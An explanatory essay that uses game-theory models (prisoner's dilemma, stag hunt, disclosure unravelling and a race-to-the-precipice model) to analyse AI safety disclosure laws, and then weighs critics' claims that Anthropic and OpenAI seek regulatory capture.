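Two equally strong labs each decide whether to keep full safety testing or cut it. The numbers in the table measure how good each outcome is for a lab, including profit, reputation and anything else its leaders care about, such as not causing a disaster.

| | Lab B keeps full testing | Lab B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps full testing | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
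| Lab A cuts testing | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Suppose Lab A expects Lab B to keep testing. A gets a payoff of 8 if it also keeps testing and 11 if it cuts testing, because it releases its model earlier and takes some of B's customers. If A expects B to cut testing, A gets 1 by continuing to test and 4 by cutting. A therefore gains 3 by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both labs cut testing and get 4 each, when both could have had 8. Game theorists call this a **prisoner's dilemma**.

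A penalty can change the result. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that the authorities catch the lab and collect. If it is 4, a lab that cuts testing alone gets 7 instead of 11, which is less than the 8 it would get by keeping full testing. If both labs cut, each gets 0, and either could get 1 by switching to full testing. Any expected penalty above 3 makes full testing the better choice whatever the other lab does. Both labs then keep full testing and get 8 each, twice what they got when both cut without a penalty, and neither pays a fine.

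But the law has to cover both labs. If it covered only A, then A would keep testing while B cut, and A would get 1, which is worse than the 4 it had with no law. A lab in A's position therefore has good reason to oppose a rule that applies only to itself and to support the same rule for everyone. It would do best under a law that bound only B, because it could then cut alone and get 11. A lab's support for "regulation" therefore means little unless we know which labs the regulation would cover.

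A rule that protects companies from competition can be bad for everyone else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, uses the example of a price war. The sellers would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers would pay more, which is why antitrust law forbids sellers to agree on prices. Competition on safety is different because failures can hurt people who never bought the product. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and neither the buyer nor the seller bears all of the harm.

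The American statutes differ from this example in one respect, because they let a lab replace its safety framework with a weaker one as long as it does so publicly. A lab that cuts openly faces an expected penalty of zero, so it is still 3 better off cutting unless the announcement itself does damage.

Disclosure might deter a lab from cutting back on safety. Customers could leave, researchers could resign, and legislators could start writing a harsher bill. If these losses came to more than the 3 a lab gains by cutting alone, exposure would deter it as a fine would. A rival could also retaliate. When labs compete over many model releases, a lab that cuts alone gains 3 once, but if its rival reads about the cut and responds in kind, both get 4 instead of 8 in every later round. Disclosure makes this possible because a lab can't respond to a cut it doesn't know about. Askell and colleagues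 consider repeated games easier to solve than single ones for this sort of reason. They also warn that very fast AI progress could make the race more like a single round, in which a lead gained now is worth more than a rival could take away by retaliating later.

### When trust is enough

The game changes if a lab that cuts testing while its rival doesn't gets 7 instead of 11. This could happen if large customers insist on seeing test results, or if an accident would cost the company more than an early release could earn. Each lab then does best by matching the other, since keeping full testing gets it 8 rather than 7 if its rival does the same, and cutting still gets it 4 rather than 1 if its rival cuts. This game is called a **stag hunt**, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but go hungry if one of them leaves to chase a hare.

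A lab in a stag hunt has to estimate how likely its rival is to keep testing. Askell and colleagues give the general condition. If *p* is that probability, a lab should keep full testing when

*p* × (payoff if both keep) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if it keeps alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff if it cuts alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if both cut).

With the new numbers, keeping is worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*, and cutting is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.75.

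| Belief that the rival will keep testing | Expected payoff from keeping | Expected payoff from cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 6.7 |

Two labs that would both prefer full testing can therefore both cut it because each is only 50% confident that the other will keep it. A law that raised their confidence to 90% would solve the problem without fining anyone for cutting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 7*p* for keeping full testing and 4 + 7*p* for cutting it. Cutting is better by 3 however much the labs trust each other, so raising their confidence alone would not change their choice.

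A published safety framework could supply this confidence, especially if the company risks a penalty for lying about it. Publication matters because each lab's choice depends on what it expects from the other, so each needs to know that the other has been reassured as well. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which he said helped to establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. A safety plan that a company files privately with a regulator doesn't give its rivals this knowledge.

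But disclosure raises confidence only if what it reveals is reassuring. If B's first system card shows that its testing is thin, A may lower its estimate from 80% to 40% and cut its own testing. Askell and colleagues note that both gains and losses of trust can be self-reinforcing.

Even a small fine is useful in a stag hunt. Without a penalty, a lab must be 75% confident that others will cooperate before it does so itself. An expected penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 2 lowers it to 25%.

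Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so nobody knows which game the labs are playing. The payoffs depend heavily on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. If that were generally true of AI, labs would have less reason to race. But they expect close competition at the front to make cooperation harder, since a lab that is slightly ahead or behind has more to gain from a shortcut. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. This supports regulation in general, but drug regulators can refuse approval, so the example is weak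 evidence for what disclosure could achieve without that power.

### Why careful labs may still keep quiet

If a careful lab benefits from showing that it is careful, it might seem to need no law to make it publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalised this idea in separate papers in 1981, in a result called **unravelling**.

In a simple example, four labs have safety grades of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each lab knows its own grade and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay more for a higher grade. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 2.5, so the lab with a 4 publishes its grade. The average among the silent labs falls to 2, so the lab with a 3 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the lab with a 2 publishes. Customers can now infer that the only silent lab has the lowest grade, which means they know all four grades without a law requiring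 disclosure.

The result depends on assumptions that fit AI poorly, including that disclosure costs nothing. If publishing costs a lab 0.6 in the same units, the lab with a 2 won't publish, because doing so would raise its price by only 0.5. At a cost of 1.1, the lab with a 3 also stays silent, and customers can no longer distinguish among the three worst labs. Publishing can also hurt an AI developer by informing its rivals. A detailed account of a model's tests and safeguards may help a competitor build the next one, and a lab that publishes alone learns nothing from its rivals in return.

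Customers also have to be able to check a lab's grade, because a 4 that any lab can claim is worthless. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers can't evaluate. They add that safety may be extremely difficult to measure even for people who understand the technical details, so a lab may not know its own grade. If a lab publishes nothing, customers can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test, which can make it convenient for the lab not to test.

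Even if unravelling worked perfectly, customers would reward only the kinds of safety they wanted to pay for. A company that buys an AI model to write software has little commercial reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and most of the weapon's possible victims are not the lab's customers.

Mandatory disclosure addresses some of these problems. Every large developer has to publish, so a careful one no longer gives information to rivals that give nothing back. Penalties for false statements make the documents more believable, and Illinois's audits should help further. But the laws let companies redact trade secrets, which brings back a little of the original problem. Even though a company has to describe what it removed, a reader can't always tell whether a missing passage contained a valuable method or an embarrassing result.

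A voluntary scheme could in principle have the same effect. Askell and colleagues compare two industry programs, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The nuclear program has the better reputation, which they suggest may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the program and impose sanctions. Individual promises are weaker still. In 2018 OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before it did. Rivals had to take this on trust, and the commitment left room to argue about which projects qualified.

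### When knowing more makes the race worse

Information can also increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

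Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 1 and a capability gap of 0.3, the weaker team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 lower. It will do so if that leaves it any chance of success, because it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader can deter it only by reducing its own safety to 0.3, because the weaker team would then have to go to 0, which makes disaster certain. The leader therefore wins, with a 70% probability of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by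 the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without risking being overtaken.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, they can't react to a narrow gap. Every team chooses the same safety level, which is μ divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, again up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

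| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

The inputs are arbitrary, so the percentages are not forecasts. Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. Public knowledge of every team's capability is generally at least as dangerous as private knowledge when enmity is high, but it is safer when enmity is low and cutting corners gains a lot of ground, as in the last column.

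The model is a weaker objection to disclosure laws than it first appears. The information in it is about how capable the teams are, while the laws mostly cover safety plans, tests and incidents. Teams in the model also predict one another's safety choices correctly, as a standard equilibrium requires, so no team cuts safety out of a mistaken belief that a rival is doing so. Disclosure could correct that mistake in a stag hunt.

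Still, the two kinds of information overlap. A report on whether a model could help build a bioweapon is partly a report on how good the model is at biology. For a released model this probably makes little difference, since rivals can try it for themselves. But if a system card revealed that a lab had a far better unreleased model, its competitors might hurry. The race model therefore offers a good reason for California to keep summaries of internal-use risk confidential, because the state can learn about the risk without informing rivals. However, confidentiality also means that rivals get no reassurance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement needs.

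### Small fines and hidden violations

A penalty can stop a prisoner's dilemma only if its expected value exceeds what a lab gains by cutting testing. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny by this standard. Even if detection were certain, a single fine would exceed 3 units only if each unit were worth less than about $333,000. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay about $400,000. A lab could save more than the fine by leaving three such positions on its testing team empty for a year, before counting anything it earned from an earlier release.

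A company with billions in revenue could easily pay dozens of these fines. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, and they apply to American labs that sell in Europe. For the state laws, the race argument works only if exposure does enough damage to deter labs, or if the labs are in a stag hunt, where a small penalty can be enough to make them cooperate.

Violations are also hard to detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws a comparison with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water because they could detect them from a distance, but they did not ban underground tests. A data centre training the next frontier model looks, from outside, much like one answering users' questions. Skipped safety tests would be just as invisible, so a regulator would have to learn of them from the company's documents, auditors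 or staff. This is a reason to take the whistleblower provisions of these laws seriously, perhaps more seriously than the fines.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each lab, like the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. Karpf agrees that unregulated competition among AI companies is a recipe for the worst outcomes, but points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it. He thinks this kind of monitoring fails without that requirement and the threat of draconian fines behind it. He compares it to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

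Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the money comes from people invested in the lab, the evaluators aren't independent. If they earn a fifth of what the lab employees working beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab. Illinois forbids an auditor's fee to depend on the result, but that doesn't stop the auditor's staff from hoping to work at the lab next. Karpf's criticism favours compulsory rules over voluntary ones, but he objects to letting the AI industry design them.

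### Rivals beyond the law's reach

In the prisoner's dilemma, a law that binds only one of the two labs leaves that lab worse off than no law would, a risk that national and state regulators face. American politicians often make this objection about China. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* disputes the idea of such a race but collects several examples. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". A technology lobbyist said that a state-by-state system would slow America down. Companies can also move, and Askell and colleagues worry that national AI rules could lead countries to compete for developers by offering lighter regulation.

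The statutes don't exempt foreign companies, and New York's applies to models developed or deployed in the state. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a developer with no American office, and harder to verify what it says about its own testing. Most of the duties also wouldn't apply to a foreign lab that earned less than $500 million, even if it published open-weight models for Americans to download.

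The strength of this objection depends on how much a rule slows the labs that obey it. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, which seems unlikely to make the United States lose its lead. A limit on training could slow labs much more. The objection is therefore much stronger against the proposals Amodei made in late 2026 than against SB 53.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limiting the pace of American AI would also hold back China. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training their own systems on another model's outputs, and could also steal models and algorithms. If American labs had less advanced models, there would be less to copy. Even if this is a good argument for slowing down, it doesn't support disclosure alone. Chinese companies can freely read published system cards, and the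 more technical detail a card contains, the more it helps a competitor, which is another reason for redactions.

Published evidence of danger might have a more useful effect abroad. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard rushes to catch up. According to the newspaper, that outcome disappears when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, but restricting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If so, reports of accidents and dangerous test results could influence developers whom American law can't reach, but only if those developers don't dismiss the reports as propaganda. An independent audit would make the reports easier to trust.

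### The "race to the top"

Anthropic builds frontier models, so it takes part in the race it wants to restrain. Amodei justifies this with what he calls the **race to the top**. A lab that behaves responsibly and succeeds commercially shows that the two are compatible, and its competitors then feel pressure to match it. In the November essay, he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

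In the prisoner's dilemma, this would move some of the payoff from a lab that cuts testing to a rival that keeps it. If customers and staff shifted 4 units of value, the lab that cut testing would get 7 and the one that kept it would get 5. Each lab would then do better to keep testing whatever its rival did, and no fine would be necessary. If they shifted less than 3 units, both labs would still cut testing.

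Such an effect is plausible in hiring, because top researchers are scarce and some of them care a lot about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own account. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and people who have just accepted a job have an incentive to tell their new employer that they admire it. His support for compulsory rules also suggests that he doesn't think the effect is strong enough on its own, and he calls the race to the bottom "very real" in the same essay. Disclosure laws could strengthen the race to the top, though, since recruits and customers can reward only the practices they know about.

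Critics reply that a safety-minded lab speeds up the race by joining it. A strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and its sales fund more powerful models. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the worry. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and no information about capabilities, adding a third team raises the probability of disaster from zero to 33%. But every team in the model has the same preferences, so it can't represent a newcomer that cares more about safety. Amodei claims that a company run on these principles can make AI less risky overall than it would be if the company didn't exist. This is very hard to test, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic.

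Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but says that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was not worried enough to delay. A defender of Amodei could reply that a lab that holds back alone loses ground in the race and changes nothing, but any lab could say this, whatever its motives. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and said that limits on the pace of progress would require coordination. A lab caught in a prisoner's dilemma would behave like this, acting alone where that puts it at little disadvantage and asking for a law where the disadvantage is large, but a lab that mainly wanted a good reputation might do the same.

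If Anthropic's entry sped up the AI race, as critics of its participation argue, that strengthens the case for a binding rule. The other labs would be under more pressure to cut back on safety, so a rule that covers every lab would have more cuts to prevent.

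## The case that regulation favours established firms

The two labs in the race example were equally strong, so a rule that bound both favoured neither. Real AI companies differ enormously in size, and the same rule can burden one far more than another. If compliance costs an established company little and its challengers a lot, the established company may end up richer than it would have been without the rule. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI think this explains much of the labs' enthusiasm for regulation. They call it **regulatory capture**, in which an industry acquires or shapes its own regulation so that it serves the industry's interests over the public's.

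The accusation could be true even if everyone is being honest about the dangers of AI. Economists worked out most of the reasoning behind it between 1971 and 1983, long before there was an AI industry.

### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His explanation was that companies often have enough at stake to lobby, while individual customers don't. If a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies, each company gains $20 million, enough to fund a large lobbying effort, while the $1 each customer loses is too little to justify the time spent reading the bill.

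Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated American airlines since 1938 without letting in a single new major carrier. The columnist Erick Erickson uses the same board as a warning about AI in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). The comparison fits a licensing system much better than it fits SB 53, because no California official can stop a company from releasing a model the way the board could stop an airline from flying.

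Part of Stigler's theory supports the opposite view. He thought small firms tend to have more influence over a regulated industry than their market share would give them, because politicians respond to more than size. Oil import quotas, for example, were generous to small refiners. SB 53's revenue threshold, which spares smaller developers most of the law's duties, looks like another example.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how sincere people can serve someone else's commercial interests. The title refers to laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists' sincerity helped the bootleggers because it gave politicians a more respectable reason to vote for the bans.

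Critics cast researchers who fear a catastrophe as the Baptists of AI, who support regulation on principle, and the leading labs as the bootleggers, who stand to profit from it. But a company can have both motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the labs' calls to slow down may be sincere, and adds that more time would also help them strategically.

Bootleggers often do the most damage by shaping the details of a rule. When Congress tightened the standards for new coal-fired power plants in 1977, many plants could have cut their pollution by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Eastern mining interests, whose coal contained more sulphur, wanted every new plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, whatever coal it burned. They largely got their way, and cleaner air cost more than it needed to. A critic of an AI bill should therefore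 look for provisions that hurt competitors and do little for safety.

### How a costly rule can raise profits

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A company that raises its competitor's costs can charge more immediately, even if the competitor stays in business.

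In an example with invented numbers, the market price of a product is $20. The leading company makes each unit for $14. Its rivals have higher costs, and the least efficient of them, the **marginal rival**, just breaks even at $20. A new safety rule adds $1 a unit to the leader's costs and $3 to each rival's. Some rivals leave the market, supply falls, and the price rises by $2.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
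|---|---|---|
| Market price | $20 | $22 |
| Leader's cost per unit | $14 | $15 |
| Leader's margin per unit | $6 | $7 |
| Marginal rival's cost per unit | $20 | $23 |
| Marginal rival's margin per unit | $0 | –$1 |

Customers pay $2 more for each unit, so the leader's margin grows by $1 even though its costs went up. It could lose up to a seventh of its sales and still make as much money as before, and it may well gain sales as rivals leave.

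The leader gains on each unit only if the price rises by more than its own costs do. If the rule exempted the rivals, the leader would still pay its extra $1, but the price would probably stay near $20 and the leader's margin would fall to about $5. An exemption for small firms can therefore give the leader a financial reason to oppose a rule it would otherwise have a financial reason to support.

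Most of the cost of complying with a disclosure law is fixed. A safety framework, for example, takes about as much work to write for a thousand customers as for ten million. A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company because it is spread over fewer sales. At a hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year, a company that sells 10 million units would pay $1 a unit, and one that sells 3.3 million would pay about $3.

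| Annual revenue | Share taken by a $10 million cost | Share if the law covers only companies above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 0% |
| $47 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the cost of complying could easily take all of the smallest company's profit, and investors might never have funded the company. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and the largest pays a negligible amount.

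The exemption creates a problem for mid-sized companies. A company whose revenue rises from $500 million to $501 million owes the full $10 million. At a 20% profit margin, it needs another $50 million in sales to make up for it. Its burden as a share of revenue is more than 90 times that of the company with $47 billion in revenue. A critic can fairly point out that these mid-sized companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders, and that tiny start-ups pose little threat.

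### Four ways a safety law could protect the leaders

#### Fixed costs

David Sacks made this argument after Amodei published his five principles on November 30, 2026. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar in 2025 and later co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. In a reply quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he called the plan's requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if a lab sells only one family of models. He thought the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

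Competitors are at a greater disadvantage when the leading firm has already made the changes a law would require. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for tougher rules on security and monitoring during training. It said that its own improvements had needed "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A law requiring such improvements would cost OpenAI little extra, while a competitor that hadn't made them would have to pay for all of them. Working with outside evaluators is also expensive. According to thezvi, labs that promised evaluators the same access as an employee have not fully delivered, partly because protecting the labs' intellectual property makes such access costly and awkward.

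Licensing also delays releases. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks called the idea of a FINRA-style regulator a "DMV for AI" in August 2026, referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected labs to wait for their models to be tested while China pulled ahead. Delays would hurt small companies most. A start-up with $60 million that spends $10 million a month would use up a third of its money during a two-month wait, while a large lab would keep selling its previous model.

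A government can have the power to block models without making every developer wait for approval. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Under that bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and evaluators would examine labs periodically. That sounds more like restaurant inspection than licensing. Amodei's November outline, which includes compulsory tests and a waiting period, is closer to what Sacks fears.

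#### Thresholds that fall, or stand still

A law that covers a few companies today may cover many more later, either because legislators lower the threshold or because more companies grow past it.

Sacks raised this objection on October 17, 2026, in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His concern was the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts that threshold at 1% of the actual frontier, if the best models now take about 10^27 operations to train.

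A fixed compute threshold also becomes cheaper to reach as the price of computing falls. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Both costs would halve if the price of computing halved.

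But coverage depends on more than the computing threshold. Anthropic's June proposal also had revenue and spending tests, and a company spokesperson said that the October draft represented the same proposals, according to Bot Mutiny. If the draft keeps those tests, a start-up could do its $14 million training run without coming under the law. Sacks's prediction would then come true only if Congress later weakened the tests or a large part of Silicon Valley grew large enough to meet them.

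The record so far partly supports both sides. Anthropic's 2026 proposals set a lower computing threshold than SB 53, but a higher revenue threshold than the company had suggested in 2025. California's legislators had also raised their revenue threshold.

#### Evaluators close to the leading labs

In September 2026 Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as the kind of group that should have desks inside the labs. According to The Alpena News, Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson adds that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, also finances AI safety groups. Erickson expects any future AI agency to take advice from organisations with the same donors.

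An evaluator friendly to a leading lab might overlook the lab's problems and be strict with its competitors. It might also design its tests around the lab's methods, so that companies with a different approach would have to imitate them. And an evaluator who sees a small company's unpublished research could later take a job at a larger one.

The critics' worries about how a system might fail are reasonable, but their evidence that it has failed is weak. Erickson links Tallinn's money to organisations that publicised a researcher's resignation, and sharing a donor with a lab doesn't show that an evaluator changed a result. Hot Air claims that all the outside auditors are separate from Anthropic in law but not in practice, and supports this partly with speculation about their private lives. METR has said it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access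 to models and computing credits.

Financial rules would catch only some of these conflicts. Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators under a rule much like the one in Illinois, which doesn't cover friendships, former colleagues or shared donors. These conflicts matter more when evaluators have more power. Under SB 53, a company may report that it used no evaluator, and an Illinois auditor can embarrass a company but can't stop it from selling a model. If an evaluator could keep a model off the market, a biased finding might be worth billions to a competitor.

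#### Duties that open-weight developers cannot meet

A lab that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off a dangerous customer and withdraw the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this with the copies people have downloaded. A law that required continuous monitoring or a working recall would therefore ban open-weight releases in practice.

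Safety tests are also harder for open-weight models to pass. Anyone with the weights can produce an "abliterated" version, which no longer refuses harmful requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, says this doesn't make the model more capable. But because users can remove the safeguards, a fair test would have to assess the model without them, and the model might fail where an equally capable closed model passed. This would protect the closed labs from competition, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk.

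Disclosure is much easier. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework and a system card like any other developer. It may be slow to learn about an incident on someone else's computer, but California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident.

Closed labs have a lot to gain from rules that raise open-weight developers' costs. If customers can download a nearly equal model and run it cheaply, closed labs can't charge much more. That makes open-weight developers good candidates for the marginal rival in Salop and Scheffman's theory. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told the same outlet that it was "very suspicious timing" for American labs to ask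 for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She also believed their safety concerns were genuine.

Sacks made a related charge on a podcast in July 2026, saying that treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would "basically put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He said, for example, that Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The concern is serious for companies that depend on such models, but it has little to do with safety frameworks or system cards.

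| Way of protecting the leaders | Under a disclosure law | Under licensing or release approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Yes, mostly for companies just above the revenue threshold | Yes, with the added cost of waiting |
| Thresholds later lowered | Yes, though the added duties are light | Yes, and newly covered companies could lose the right to release |
| Evaluators close to leading labs | Hardly, unless the law also requires audits | Yes, because a finding could block a product |
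| Duties that open-weight developers cannot meet | Hardly | Yes, if approval depends on monitoring, recall or safeguards that users can't remove |

The capture argument is thus much stronger against licensing than against the disclosure laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. Critics can reply that disclosure prepares the way for licensing, and that reply is harder to dismiss because Anthropic went from supporting disclosure to supporting licensing within a year.

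### Who makes the argument

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". SB 53 was the only major law of this kind that had just passed, and it did not apply to most start-ups. Sacks had acknowledged that May that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but said people were exaggerating it.

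In late November 2026, he replied to Amodei with a more specific criticism. According to Freedom Bunker, he wrote, "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," and pointed to a gap between Amodei's words and the work of Anthropic's lobbyists. The draft bill's lower computing threshold gives him some evidence for this that he didn't have in 2025.

Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a government adviser. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept investments in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, and he denied having a conflict of interest. An investor in many young AI companies has a financial reason to oppose rules that might burden them.

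Joe Lonsdale co-founded the data company Palantir, runs the investment firm 8VC and owns part of Anthropic. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He was objecting mainly to people close to the two companies who fund outside campaigns for stricter rules. If regulation did protect Anthropic from competition, his shares would gain value, so his warning goes against one of his interests. It may serve others, since 8VC also backs technology companies that could face new rules.

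Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, wants more regulation but doesn't want governments to let OpenAI and Anthropic form a "safety cartel". He points to the EU's AI Act as a better way to set the rules. He told Tom's Hardware that many people in the labs hold their views on safety "very genuinely", but he thinks the two companies are commercially vulnerable because they "don't have huge moats".

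Other critics also support regulation but, because of the danger of capture, want the law written without the labs. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) opposes leaving the design of regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) accepts that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but notes that such rules do not address concentration in the technology market. It calls for a new agency to promote competition as well as enforce safety testing.

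Commenting on OpenAI's request to California, Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a regulatory "moat" around the established companies by pushing costs onto "smaller upstarts". He also thought that the protections might be necessary. His company specialises in AI control systems and could gain customers from rules that make developers buy more of them, so he had some reason to praise OpenAI's request without mentioning the moat.

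People who build open-weight models have the most direct commercial stake. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X to a senator who was alarmed by Anthropic's account of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. LeCun wrote that people seeking regulatory capture were frightening everyone with dubious studies so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". That would have hurt Meta, which had its own open Llama models. But LeCun had argued for years that people exaggerated the dangers of AI, so Meta's interests need not explain his opinion.

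### What the labs and their defenders reply

Anthropic's main answer is that it asks for exemptions. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping their smaller competitors (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*). In his November essay he wrote that the regulation Anthropic had supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

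Under the existing state laws, the exemptions for smaller companies are a good answer to this argument. In the pricing example, a leader that pays to comply while its rivals don't earns less than before. The exemptions also refute the claim that SB 53 buries ordinary start-ups in paperwork. They are a weaker answer for a company with $600 million in revenue, and later legislators might not keep them.

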